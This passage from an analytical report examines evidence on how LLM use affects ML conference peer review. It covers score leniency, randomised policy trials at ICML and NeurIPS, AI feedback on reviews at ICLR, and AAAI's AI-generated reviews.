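A within-paper comparison avoids this. For each of the 10,945 ICLR papers that had both kinds of review, Sharma and colleagues subtracted the average human score from the average LLM-assisted score. The difference was +0.244 for human-written papers and +0.340 for LLM-assisted ones, so LLM-assisted reviews were still more lenient than human reviews of the same paper. But the extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers fell from 0.376 to 0.096, and the evidence that it differs from zero is weak (p = 0.058).

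Much of that remaining 0.096 may come from weak papers. The team used the score from one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of quality, then compared the paper's other reviews. Where that score was 3 or lower, LLM-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones. For better papers, the gap was almost zero.

LLM-assisted papers were also more often weak. By this measure, 173 of 333 (52%) fell in the lowest group, compared with 2,595 of 9,436 human-written papers (28%). If an LLM-assisted review added 0.45 points to any weak paper and 0.15 to any other, regardless of how the paper was written, LLM-assisted papers would gain 0.31 points on average and human-written papers 0.23. LLM-assisted papers would seem to get special treatment, even though the reviewers had treated all equally weak papers alike.

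This explanation is probably mostly right, but not all the evidence fits it neatly. If quality explained everything, β₃ should fall to about zero when the regression compares only papers of similar quality, but it stays at about 0.5 among papers of middling quality. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to remaining differences between papers, because the within-paper comparison finds no significant favouritism in any quality group. But those groups contain very few LLM-assisted papers, with 66 where the set-aside score was 5 and 65 where it was 6. At NeurIPS 2025, β₃ was also significant, at 0.183 on a six-point scale (p = 0.031). Strong favouritism looks unlikely, but a small amount could easily go undetected in these data.

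The leniency nearly disappears among accepted papers. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews of accepted human-written papers scored 0.05 points lower than human reviews. In the NeurIPS data, which cover mostly accepted papers, the difference was close to zero in both years, and at ICML 2025 it was +0.08 on a five-point scale. These figures are poor evidence that reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML are less lenient, because a weak paper with one generous LLM-assisted review and three harsh human ones usually gets rejected and is then missing from a sample of accepted papers.

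Leniency towards only weak papers is also a mild form of rating compression, because it narrows the range of scores and makes strong and weak papers harder to tell apart. A conference then becomes less able to screen out papers whose evidence does not support their claims. Sharma and colleagues do not report leniency separately for safety papers, so nobody knows whether it is larger or smaller for those papers.

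### Scores at ICLR 2026

Emi reports that in Pangram's data on ICLR 2026, too, average scores rose with the amount of AI involvement in the review. Emi's chart shows the averages, which Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives as roughly 4.1 for fully human-written reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones, on a scale that runs to 10.

The gap of about 0.3 is close to the raw gap in the earlier ICLR data. But it comes from comparing different people's reviews of different papers, so it is weak evidence for Emi's view that reviewers are letting the model judge.

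An average is also a poor guide to any one review. A researcher's blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, describes a promising ICLR 2026 paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both of which Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. According to the post, earlier community analyses found that AI-generated reviews were harsher than human ones.

### Agreement with final decisions

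Sharma and colleagues also checked how often a review's score matched the conference's decision. They counted a match when a reviewer scored an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper at 5 or below. Human reviews matched 77.7% of the time, and LLM-assisted reviews matched 73.8% of the time.

| Score of the set-aside human review | Human reviews matching the decision | LLM-assisted reviews matching the decision | Difference in percentage points |
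|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.4% | 80.7% | −6.7 |
| 3 | 80.8% | 73.5% | −7.3 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 69.5% | −5.5 |
| 6 | 76.0% | 74.9% | −1.1 |
| 8 | 78.8% | 79.2% | +0.4 |
| 10 | 79.9% | 74.6% | −5.3 |

Rejecting every paper would have matched about 69% of ICLR's decisions in these two years. Human reviews beat that baseline by about 9 points and LLM-assisted reviews by about 5, so the overall gap of 3.9 points between them is relatively large. Leniency explains much of the difference. Among papers with a set-aside score of 5, 91.6% of the LLM-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favoured a rejected paper.

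Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026. Using Pangram's labels, they took 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review and tested how well each kind of score predicted the decision. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.822 for average human scores and 0.710 for average AI scores, where 0.5 would be guessing. Part of this gap is probably due to human averages including more scores, which makes them less noisy. About a fifth of reviews were AI-generated, so a typical paper in this group would have one AI score and perhaps three human ones.

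Area chairs base their decisions largely on the reviews, so the decision is not an independent test of a review. These results therefore do not establish that human reviews are more accurate. If three humans score a paper 3 and one LLM-assisted review gives it an 8, the area chair will usually reject it. The human reviews then match the decision partly because they outnumber the LLM-assisted one.

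Suppose a paper claims its method reliably detects deception in language models. Three reviewers like it, but a fourth, with help from an LLM, notices that the test data leaked into the training data. If the area chair sides with the majority and accepts the paper, only the three mistaken reviews match the decision.

Area chairs may also give less weight to a review because it looks machine-written. This could have affected Baumann and colleagues' result, since ICLR 2026 told area chairs which reviews its detectors had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Measuring accuracy reliably would require a standard outside the review process, such as known errors in the papers or later attempts to replicate their findings.

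### When area chairs use an LLM

Sharma and colleagues found that ICLR accepted papers with LLM-assisted meta-reviews more often than other papers with similar scores. They used a logistic regression that adjusted for the average score, the spread of the scores and the subject area. An LLM-assisted meta-review was associated with about 24% higher odds of acceptance (a log-odds coefficient of 0.214). For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean a chance of about 55%.

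The published confidence interval, 0.204 to 0.224, is much too narrow. With about 19,000 papers, an ordinary logistic regression can estimate an effect like this only to within about 0.06 at best. The true effect is still probably above zero, but its size is quite uncertain.

The decision may also affect whether an area chair uses an LLM. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs might use one to write up acceptances, which mostly involve summarising favourable reviews, and write rejections themselves because these need more careful argument. Lenient area chairs might also be keener on LLMs. Area chairs are less likely to have copied a model's verdict, since GPT-4o accepted far fewer papers than they did when the team gave it the same reviews.

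In the same regression, each extra point in a paper's average score adds 3.327 to the log-odds of acceptance. If one of four reviews is 0.25 points too generous, the average rises by about 0.06 and the log-odds by about 0.21. This raises a threshold paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to about 55%. The result is close to Russo and colleagues' estimate for borderline papers, which makes their figure more believable than its statistics alone would. But the calculation assumes that area chairs give the extra fraction of a point the same weight as any other.

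### Who chooses to use a model

Within-paper comparisons control for differences between papers but not, as Gusev (2026) points out in *Twice-Told Critiques*, for differences between reviewers. Two people reviewing the same paper may differ in expertise, effort and temperament. The one who knows the subject less well is probably more likely to ask an LLM for help and may also be reluctant to give a harsh score, so that reviewer might have given the same 5 without the model.

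Some evidence suggests that reviewers who use LLMs are less sure of themselves. In Sharma and colleagues' within-paper data on human-written papers, reviewers whose reviews were LLM-assisted reported confidence 0.116 points lower on a five-point scale. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews became longer and more standardised after LLMs appeared, particularly those by low-confidence reviewers. Both results are consistent with low confidence causing leniency, but neither shows that it does.

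Comparing the same reviewers' scores from before and after they had LLMs would help, as would assigning LLM access at random. The ICML 2026 trial assigned access at random, and Kim and colleagues found that its LLM policy had almost no effect on scores. This makes selection a more plausible explanation for at least part of the leniency, although many reviewers ignored the policy.

### Mislabelled reviews

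All of these comparisons depend on detectors to sort the reviews, and detectors disagree. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared its own detector with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. Pangram's labelled 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while Sem-Detect's labelled only 5%. The detector that Gusev used also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished.

Random labelling errors shrink the measured gap in scores between the two groups. If the true gap is 0.30, but 20% of the reviews labelled LLM-assisted are really human and 10% of those labelled human are really LLM-assisted, the measured gap will be 0.30 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 0.21. Such errors would make the studies understate the leniency of LLM-assisted reviews.

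Errors that depend on a review's tone are more worrying, because they could create a gap where none exists. Russo and colleagues list the words most typical of the reviews their detector flagged, including "commendable", "meticulous" and "excels". A reviewer who likes a paper is more likely to use such words, with or without an LLM. Some favourable human reviews may therefore end up in the LLM-assisted group and raise its average score.

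Gusev tested whether LLM-like style alone could explain his findings on how often reviewers repeat each other's criticisms. He took ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, treated the 45% that looked most LLM-like as if the detector had flagged them, and repeated his comparison. The effect he had found in recent reviews was absent or reversed in 2020 to 2022 and close to zero in 2023, so style alone did not produce it. The same check on scores would show whether reviewers who write in that style were already more generous in 2020.

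### Scores after the rebuttal, and a noisy measure of quality

Sharma and colleagues could see only final scores, because the reviewing website overwrites a score when a reviewer changes it. They cite research showing that 75% to 81% of reviews keep their original score, and argue that discussion pulls reviewers towards agreement, which would shrink any gap in scores. But LLM-assisted reviewers might also raise their scores more readily when authors object, particularly if they never felt strongly about the criticism. Some of the leniency would then arise during the rebuttal.

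Pangram's comparison suggests that at least part of the gap existed before reviewers revised their scores. Emi published the comparison in mid-November 2025, when most reviewers had probably not yet made revisions.

Human scores are also a weak measure of paper quality. In a sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between human reviewers' scores. A 3 from one human reviewer is therefore weak evidence that a paper is bad, and Sharma and colleagues' lowest group must include many decent papers that happened to get a low score. If LLM-assisted reviews are lenient only towards truly weak papers, including these decent papers lowers the measured effect, and the real leniency is greater than 0.4 to 0.5 points.

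The measure could also exaggerate leniency, because it uses a human opinion as the standard. Human reviewers may share tastes that have little to do with whether a paper is sound, such as a dislike of work that only tests existing methods. An LLM-assisted review unaffected by that dislike will look lenient towards such papers, even when its score is fairer.

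## Randomised experiments at working conferences

Comparing submitted reviews doesn't show whether a language model made a reviewer more generous or whether generous reviewers are more likely to use one. Organisers can find out with an experiment that assigns reviewers by lottery to different rules on language model use. The groups will then have roughly the same numbers of experts, novices, harsh reviewers, kind reviewers and people with too many papers to read, and will also be similar in ways nobody has thought to measure. If the groups' scores differ by more than chance would produce, the rule caused the difference.

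Random assignment also means that nobody has to sort the reviews with an unreliable detector, because the organisers know which group each reviewer was in. However, a conference can only assign reviewers a rule or a tool. It can't make them use an LLM or stop them from using ChatGPT at home. The experiment therefore measures the effect of assigning the rule or tool, whether or not reviewers follow the rule or use the tool.

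ICLR ran a randomised experiment in late 2024, while reviewing papers for its 2025 conference, and ICML and NeurIPS each ran one in 2026. AAAI's 2026 pilot, the subject of *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026), had no control group because every main-track paper received an AI review.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

The ICML trial grew out of a compromise. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes two small surveys of past reviewers. Of the 74 people who answered the second, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a complete ban on LLMs, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that let them give papers to a model. The surveys also suggested that around 40% of reviewers would struggle without an LLM to help with their writing, and might stop reviewing. The conference's organisers concluded that any single policy would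 alienate much of the community, so they adopted two policies.

The conservative policy banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their own text. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review. Both policies prohibited LLM-generated reviews, so the trial compares a ban with limited help and does not test how LLM-generated reviews compare with human ones.

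Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers. Any of these authors who also reviewed had to be willing to follow the ban themselves. Among the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% the permissive policy, and 49.9% would accept either. ICML held its lotteries only among papers and reviewers whose stated preferences allowed both policies.

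### A lottery for papers and a lottery for reviewers

The first lottery covered the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. ICML switched 1,686 of them, about 10%, to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. Only reviewers under the ban could review the switched papers. The remaining papers could have reviewers under either policy, so the contrast between the two groups is weaker than if those papers had only reviewers under the permissive policy.

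The second lottery covered reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. ICML assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. By chance, 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group. For each of these papers, Kim and colleagues subtracted the average for the reviewers under the ban from the average for those under the permissive policy.

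Randomly assigning papers to the policy can show whether it changes what happens to a paper, while randomly assigning reviewers can show whether different rules lead two people to judge the same paper differently.

| Outcome | Papers switched to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy | Permissive minus ban, same paper (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
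| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Review length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chairs' quality rating (standardised) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The policy made almost no difference to acceptance, scores or confidence. The estimates are quite precise because there were so many papers. The published standard deviations and group sizes imply that the permissive policy changed a paper's mean score by between −0.02 and +0.05 points. For acceptance, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way.

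An average could hide a change that affects only some papers, such as leniency towards weak ones, so Kim and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of mean scores in the two groups. They found no significant difference. They then grouped 12,297 permissive-policy papers with exactly four reviewers by how many of those reviewers were under the permissive policy. Outcomes were similar across these groups, from none to all four.

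### Longer reviews, and slightly better ratings

Papers left under the permissive policy got reviews that were on average 250 characters longer, which is about 7%, or perhaps two sentences. The reviewer lottery gives a similar increase of 199 characters.

Area chairs also rated the reviews of these papers slightly higher, on a scale from 0 to 6. Because some area chairs are more generous than others, Kim and colleagues converted each rating into its distance from that area chair's average, in standard deviations. Ratings were 0.08 standard deviations higher under the permissive policy (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.12).

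Area chairs may simply have preferred longer reviews. Each extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, so 250 characters would account for about 0.05 of the 0.08 advantage. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length in a regression, the advantage fell to 0.04. They cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. But adjusting for length could also remove a real benefit if some reviews were longer because they explained their criticisms better.

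The ratings may also understate the usefulness of permissive-policy reviews, because ICML told area chairs to give the lowest mark, 0, to a review that appeared to be fully LLM-generated. An area chair who suspected this might have marked down a review whose criticisms were correct. The true advantage in usefulness could therefore be larger than 0.08. It could also be zero, because area chairs rated the reviews by impression, without a list of the papers' known errors to check against.

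The reviewer lottery found no difference in quality ratings, but it had ratings from both groups for only 560 papers. Its confidence interval includes 0.08, so the result doesn't contradict a difference of that size.

### From the effect of the policy to the effect of LLM use

These results don't show that LLMs have no effect on scores, because many reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway. In the reviewer lottery, Pangram labelled 48.2% of reviews as human-written under one policy and 35.4% under the other, a difference of only 12.8 percentage points.

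If the ban never made anyone more likely to use an LLM, then out of every 100 reviews in this lottery, about 35 would look human-written under either policy and about 52 would show signs of an LLM even under the ban. Only the other 13 would depend on the policy. If using an LLM made each of those 13 reviewers half a point more generous, which is a lot on a six-point scale, the average across all 100 reviews would rise by only 0.065 points. The trial could easily miss an increase that small.

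A standard correction for this dilution is to divide by the change in use:

effect of LLM use = effect of assignment ÷ change in the share of reviews involving an LLM

Kim and colleagues do not publish this calculation, but their figures allow it. In the reviewer lottery, the interval for scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing both ends by 0.128 gives a range of about −0.5 to +0.55 points. The result is therefore consistent with LLM use having lowered or raised these reviewers' scores by as much as half a point.

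The paper lottery is more informative because it included more papers and changed LLM use more. Pangram labelled 58.8% of the reviews of switched papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers left under the permissive policy, a gap of 21.8 percentage points. Dividing the interval of −0.02 to +0.05 by that gap (0.218) gives roughly −0.1 to +0.2 points.

That range still includes an effect as large as the leniency in ICLR's submitted reviews. Sharma and colleagues found a within-paper gap of about 0.24 points there, on a scale from 1 to 10. ICML's scale spans five points and ICLR's spans nine, so the equivalent gap at ICML would be about 0.13. The paper lottery's best estimate is about 0.06, about half that. This slightly favours the view that lenient people choose to use LLMs, but the range is too wide to settle the question. An average shift of half a point looks unlikely, at least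 for the kind of use that the policy changed.

If all of a paper's reviews involved an LLM instead of none, the same division gives a change in its chance of acceptance of between about −12 and +8 percentage points. The range is wide because acceptance is a yes-or-no outcome, which carries less information per paper than a score, and even 16,877 papers are too few to estimate a diluted effect on it precisely.

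### What the division assumes

The correction works only if the policy affects scores solely through LLM use. ICML showed each reviewer their policy on the reviewing website and repeated it on every paper. A reviewer who never uses LLMs might still have read more carefully, or judged more harshly, after repeated reminders of a strict ban. Dividing by 0.128 would magnify even a small effect of this kind. If the ban alone lowered scores by 0.03 points, the estimate from the reviewer lottery would be off by about 0.23 points (0.03 ÷ 0.128).

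It also assumes that Pangram measures LLM use correctly. Pangram misses most light polishing, so the policy may have changed behaviour by more than 12.8 points, which would make the range narrower. Dividing instead by the 69-point gap in the survey (91.5% versus 22.5%) gives a range of only about −0.1 to +0.1 for the reviewer lottery. But the survey included people who had chosen their policy, and those under the ban had a reason to hide their use, so 69 points is probably too large.

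The survey also counts light use that Pangram can't detect, such as asking a model to explain a theorem. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that light use has little effect on scores, but much weaker evidence about use heavy enough to change the text.

Other errors could widen the range. Reviewers under the ban had more reason to disguise LLM text, and if they did so successfully, the true gap in use was smaller than Pangram measured. Pangram also checked only 500 reviews from each randomised group, and given the confidence intervals for the two shares, the gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 points. A gap of 7 points would nearly double the range for the reviewer lottery, to about one point either way.

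Even with a perfect measure of LLM use, the trial would provide information only about reviewers who changed their behaviour because of the policy. These reviewers had said they would accept either policy and then more or less did what ICML asked. A reviewer who has a model write the whole review, which both policies forbid, would probably have done so in either group and so would not have affected the difference between the groups. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about LLM-generated reviews, which are the greater worry for anyone relying on review to catch a false safety claim.

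Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern policies and not particular forms of LLM use. They also argue that non-compliance alone cannot explain the near-zero effects, because the policy did change how much reviewers used LLMs. But use changed by only 12.8 points, so the effects could be near zero either because LLM use doesn't matter or because the change was too small to show that it does.

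For a conference choosing its rules, the effect of assigning papers to a policy matters more than the undiluted effect of LLM use. The trial is good evidence that average scores and the acceptance rate would have hardly changed if ICML had put all the papers in the first lottery under the ban, enforced as it was in 2026. It is not evidence about what would happen if reviewers actually obeyed the ban.

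The published results are also not much help on safety papers, because they aren't broken down by subject. Even a breakdown would have limited value. If 8% of the switched papers were about safety, roughly their share of accepted papers, there would be about 135 of them, and the margin of error on their mean score would be about ±0.13 points before any correction for dilution.

### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

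ICLR tested a different use of LLMs, in which reviewers assessed the papers and the model commented on their reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly divided the submissions into three equal groups. In one group no reviews were eligible for feedback, in another half were, and in the third all were. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

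About an hour after a reviewer in the feedback group submitted a review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the review and the paper, but not the scores. Two copies of the model independently looked for vague comments, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. A third copy merged their suggestions, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the rest. The feedback then had to pass four automated tests, one of which checked that it did more than restate the reviewer's comment. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

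One reviewer asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models from Meta. The system's feedback directed the reviewer to the Llama 2 results already in the paper and prompted them to check whether these answered the question. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead, which saved the authors from answering a question they had already dealt with. Most feedback was less pointed. Nearly half of it was a request to make a concern about methods more specific. The system rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage.

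Feedback went to 18,946 reviews. Another 2,692 received none because the model rated them good enough already, and 829 received none because the model's feedback failed the tests. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The recipients are not a perfectly random group, since they exclude reviewers whose reviews needed no feedback. But even if none of the excluded reviewers revised their reviews, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22.4%, still more than twice the control rate.

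### Did the feedback make reviews better?

Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. This is evidence of improvement, but the sample was favourable. Thakkar and colleagues drew the 100 cases from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who received suggestions did not revise their reviews, and reviewers adopted fewer than one in five of all the suggestions.

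The comparison also has no control group of reviewers who revised without feedback, and they probably improve their reviews too. Reviewers who revise may also be more conscientious to begin with. For example, those who submitted early were more likely to revise, which reintroduces the selection bias that random assignment is supposed to remove.

Comparisons between the full randomised groups are safer, and they show small effects. Reviews in the feedback group grew by 14 more words than those in the control group. Authors' rebuttals were 6% longer, and reviewers' replies to them were 5.5% longer. The longer exchanges could mean a livelier discussion or just more text to read and answer.

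ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review selected for feedback, compared with 30.8% of those with none. Thakkar and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant and conclude that feedback did not substantially change acceptance rates. But if the groups were equal in size as planned, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the experiment can't exclude a three-point gain, which would be worth knowing about. Average score changes during the review period, before authors replied to their reviews, also did not differ significantly between the groups.

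The system would not be expected to affect decisions. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the aim as improving the discussion between authors and reviewers, not arguing for or against papers. The system made reviews more specific, meaning that their comments were tied more closely to particular content in the paper, but it was not designed to add criticisms of its own. If a reviewer overlooked a leak between the training and test data of a deception detector, the system would help them phrase their other comments more clearly but would not mention the leak.

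Reviewers themselves noticed this limit. For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed people who had used the system at ICLR. Reviewers welcomed help with clarity but questioned how much substance the feedback had, and resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their judgement. In one example, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on a single, unpopular family of models. The feedback praised the suggestion to try a better-known family and proposed asking the authors why they had chosen the first one, which made the criticism more courteous but perhaps less forceful.

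The model in this experiment dates from June 2024, and current models are much more capable. A newer model might find real errors if its designers instructed it to. The ICLR result is evidence about a cautiously designed system with a narrow task, and shouldn't count for or against tools that check a paper's claims.

### Three ways of reviewing at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS designed an experiment that avoids several of the problems at ICML. For each paper, it randomly assigned each participating reviewer to one of three conditions. In the first, the reviewer worked without an LLM. In the second, the reviewer could talk to an LLM through the reviewing website with minimal guidance. In the third, the website gave more structured guidance on using the LLM. Area chairs assessed the reviews without knowing which condition each came from.

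The website logged everything reviewers typed and all the model's answers, so the researchers can see what people used the model for instead of guessing from the style of their reviews. For example, they can distinguish a reviewer who asked for an explanation of a proof from one who asked what was wrong with the paper. If only some reviewers used the tool when it was available, the researchers could also use the logs to measure the change in use, which the ICML trial could only estimate with Pangram.

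Assigning conditions paper by paper also helps because the same person may review one paper with the model and another without it, so a generous reviewer will tend to contribute to both sides of the comparison.

The experiment includes only reviewers who agreed to take part and papers whose authors consented. An earlier plan, in the NeurIPS handbook, would have had every reviewer assess some papers with an approved LLM and some without. Reviewers who secretly rely on a model may be the least willing to let a conference log their chats with one. The logs also can't show whether someone in the unassisted condition opened a chatbot in another window, and if many did, the measured effect would again be too small.

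The experiment does not cover some of the most relevant safety papers. It leaves out the NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track, where reviewers are banned from using any LLM. That track takes new benchmarks and papers on how to test AI systems, so a benchmark for dangerous capabilities would fit there.

NeurIPS scheduled its decisions for late September, but it does not appear to have published any results from the experiment by early December 2026.

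## Testing what LLM reviews say: specificity, depth and errors found

The conference experiments measured scores, length and impressions of quality, so they provide little evidence on whether a review's criticisms are right. To study that, researchers have compared the comments that models and people make on the same papers, asked people to rate both kinds of review, and planted errors in papers to see which reviewers find them.

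A review's specificity is how closely its comments are tied to the paper, and its critical depth is how far it tests whether the evidence supports the paper's main claims. Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes a model refuse to help build weapons. In the paper's test, the model answered 61% of 200 dangerous requests before the training and 3% after. A vague comment, which would fit almost any paper, might read: "The evaluation is somewhat limited, and the authors should consider additional settings and baselines." A specific one might read: "According to Appendix B, one program wrote both the training requests and the 200 test requests, so the model may only have learned that program's wording. Please test it on requests written by people."

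The second comment also has critical depth, because the paper's main claim could fail if the reviewer is right. But a comment can be specific and still shallow. For example, a reviewer who points out an undefined symbol in Equation 4 and a missing label in Figure 2 has made two specific comments without testing the paper's claim. Studies of review text mostly measure specificity because it is easier to count. Tests with planted errors come closer to measuring depth.

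### Counting references to the paper

In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. They treat a review as specific if it refers to concrete parts of the paper, such as figures, equations and theorems, and cites work that a reader can look up. They used a program to count the references to parts of the paper, and a small language model to judge whether each review engaged with the mathematics. For the 2025 papers, they also split the human reviews into individual criticisms and used another model to judge how many of these the generated review covered.

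| Reviewer | Length in tokens | References to parts of the paper | References per 1,000 tokens | Reviews engaging with the mathematics | Human-noted weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 532 | 2.26 | 4.2 | 42.7% | Not measured |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 2.47 | 1.7 | 75.8% | 93% |
| Qwen | 1,120 | 4.96 | 4.4 | 68.6% | 84% |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 2.77 | 4.1 | 40.3% | 73% |
| Gemma | 898 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 32.9% | 77% |
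| DeepSeek | 637 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 28.6% | 70% |

Whether LLM reviews are vague depends on the model. DeepSeek and Gemma wrote longer reviews than people did but made about a third as many references to the paper. GPT-5 made slightly more references than people did, but its reviews were 2.7 times as long. OpenReviewer, a small model trained to write critical paper reviews, came closest to the human pattern.

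The number of references is a crude measure, since "Figure 3 is clear" counts as much as a serious objection to Figure 3. Żurawicki and colleagues compared it with ratings from a model trained on human judgements of review quality, and found correlations of only 0.39 for generated reviews and 0.30 for human ones. An extended prompt also raised the number of references by a factor of 1.2 to 5.5, depending on the model.

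None of the four general-purpose models, which had no web search, gave a citation in a standard format. Human reviewers hardly did better, with about one such citation for every nine reviews.

Submitted reviews have become less specific by this measure. The average number of references fell from 2.93 at ICLR 2022 to 2.06 at ICLR 2025, and from 2.12 at NeurIPS 2021 to 1.77 at NeurIPS 2025. Growing LLM use could explain the decline, but so could recruiting less experienced reviewers.

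### Which weaknesses models and people raise

Żurawicki and colleagues conclude that models frequently overlook weaknesses that people note. This fits DeepSeek, which missed 30% of them, better than GPT-5, which missed 7%. However, GPT-5 listed 10.2 weaknesses per review, compared with 5.6 for human reviewers, and a small model matched the two lists. If "limited evaluation" counts as a match for "no tests on long documents", a long enough list will match nearly every weakness that people note.

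*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a much larger study with human experts, found less overlap between AI and human reviews than PRAIB did. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, and a second human covered 25.8%. The AI figure is probably far below PRAIB's 93% mostly because the matching was stricter, though the fields also differ. The comparison within the study is more informative, and it shows that the AI reviewer covered about as many of the points as a second human did.

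Roughly a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer made, so adding one AI review to a panel should bring in some new criticisms. Each further AI review would add less, because AI reviews overlap more with each other than human reviews do. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of AI reviews shared 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviews.

Human and LLM reviewers also emphasise different weaknesses. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each review the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers with the same instructions. The papers were on matched topics, and a third had been rejected. The researchers then grouped the weaknesses in the human and generated reviews into 14 themes by similarity of meaning. The models more often criticised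 missing or weak comparisons with baselines (existing methods that a new one should beat), while human reviewers more often criticised the lack of analysis of computing costs.

One possible reason is that a model can ask for another baseline after reading only the results table, and the request is rarely wrong. People who might use the method have to pay for the computing. But the study did not check whether any of the criticisms were correct, so it doesn't show which side's priorities were better.

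In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) labelled each review comment by topic and found another difference. Human reviewers focused more on clear writing and novelty, while GPT-5.1 and the team's own review system focused more on validity. That is encouraging for safety papers, where validity matters most, if the comments on validity are right.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

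AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. Area chairs and other senior committee members could read the AI review when they chose which papers to advance to a second phase. Authors whose papers advanced could then respond to it.

The system used a model to examine each paper in five stages, covering its story (roughly, how it frames the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could search the web for related work and run Python code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

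The organisers invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews, and Biswas reports 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

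These figures come from people who chose to answer. Authors sent in 575 responses about AI reviews, or one for every 40 papers. They gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, pooling the answers makes human reviews look worse than they are.

Biswas also found that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps for reasons unrelated to quality. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented evidence in NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025) that authors rate a review more highly when it is positive about their paper. AAAI's AI reviews could not recommend rejection, as human reviewers could. This can't be the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more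 thorough.

Committee members gave more mixed answers about what the AI review added. While 46.6% agreed that it found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it raised important points the human reviews had left out, and 37.6% disagreed.

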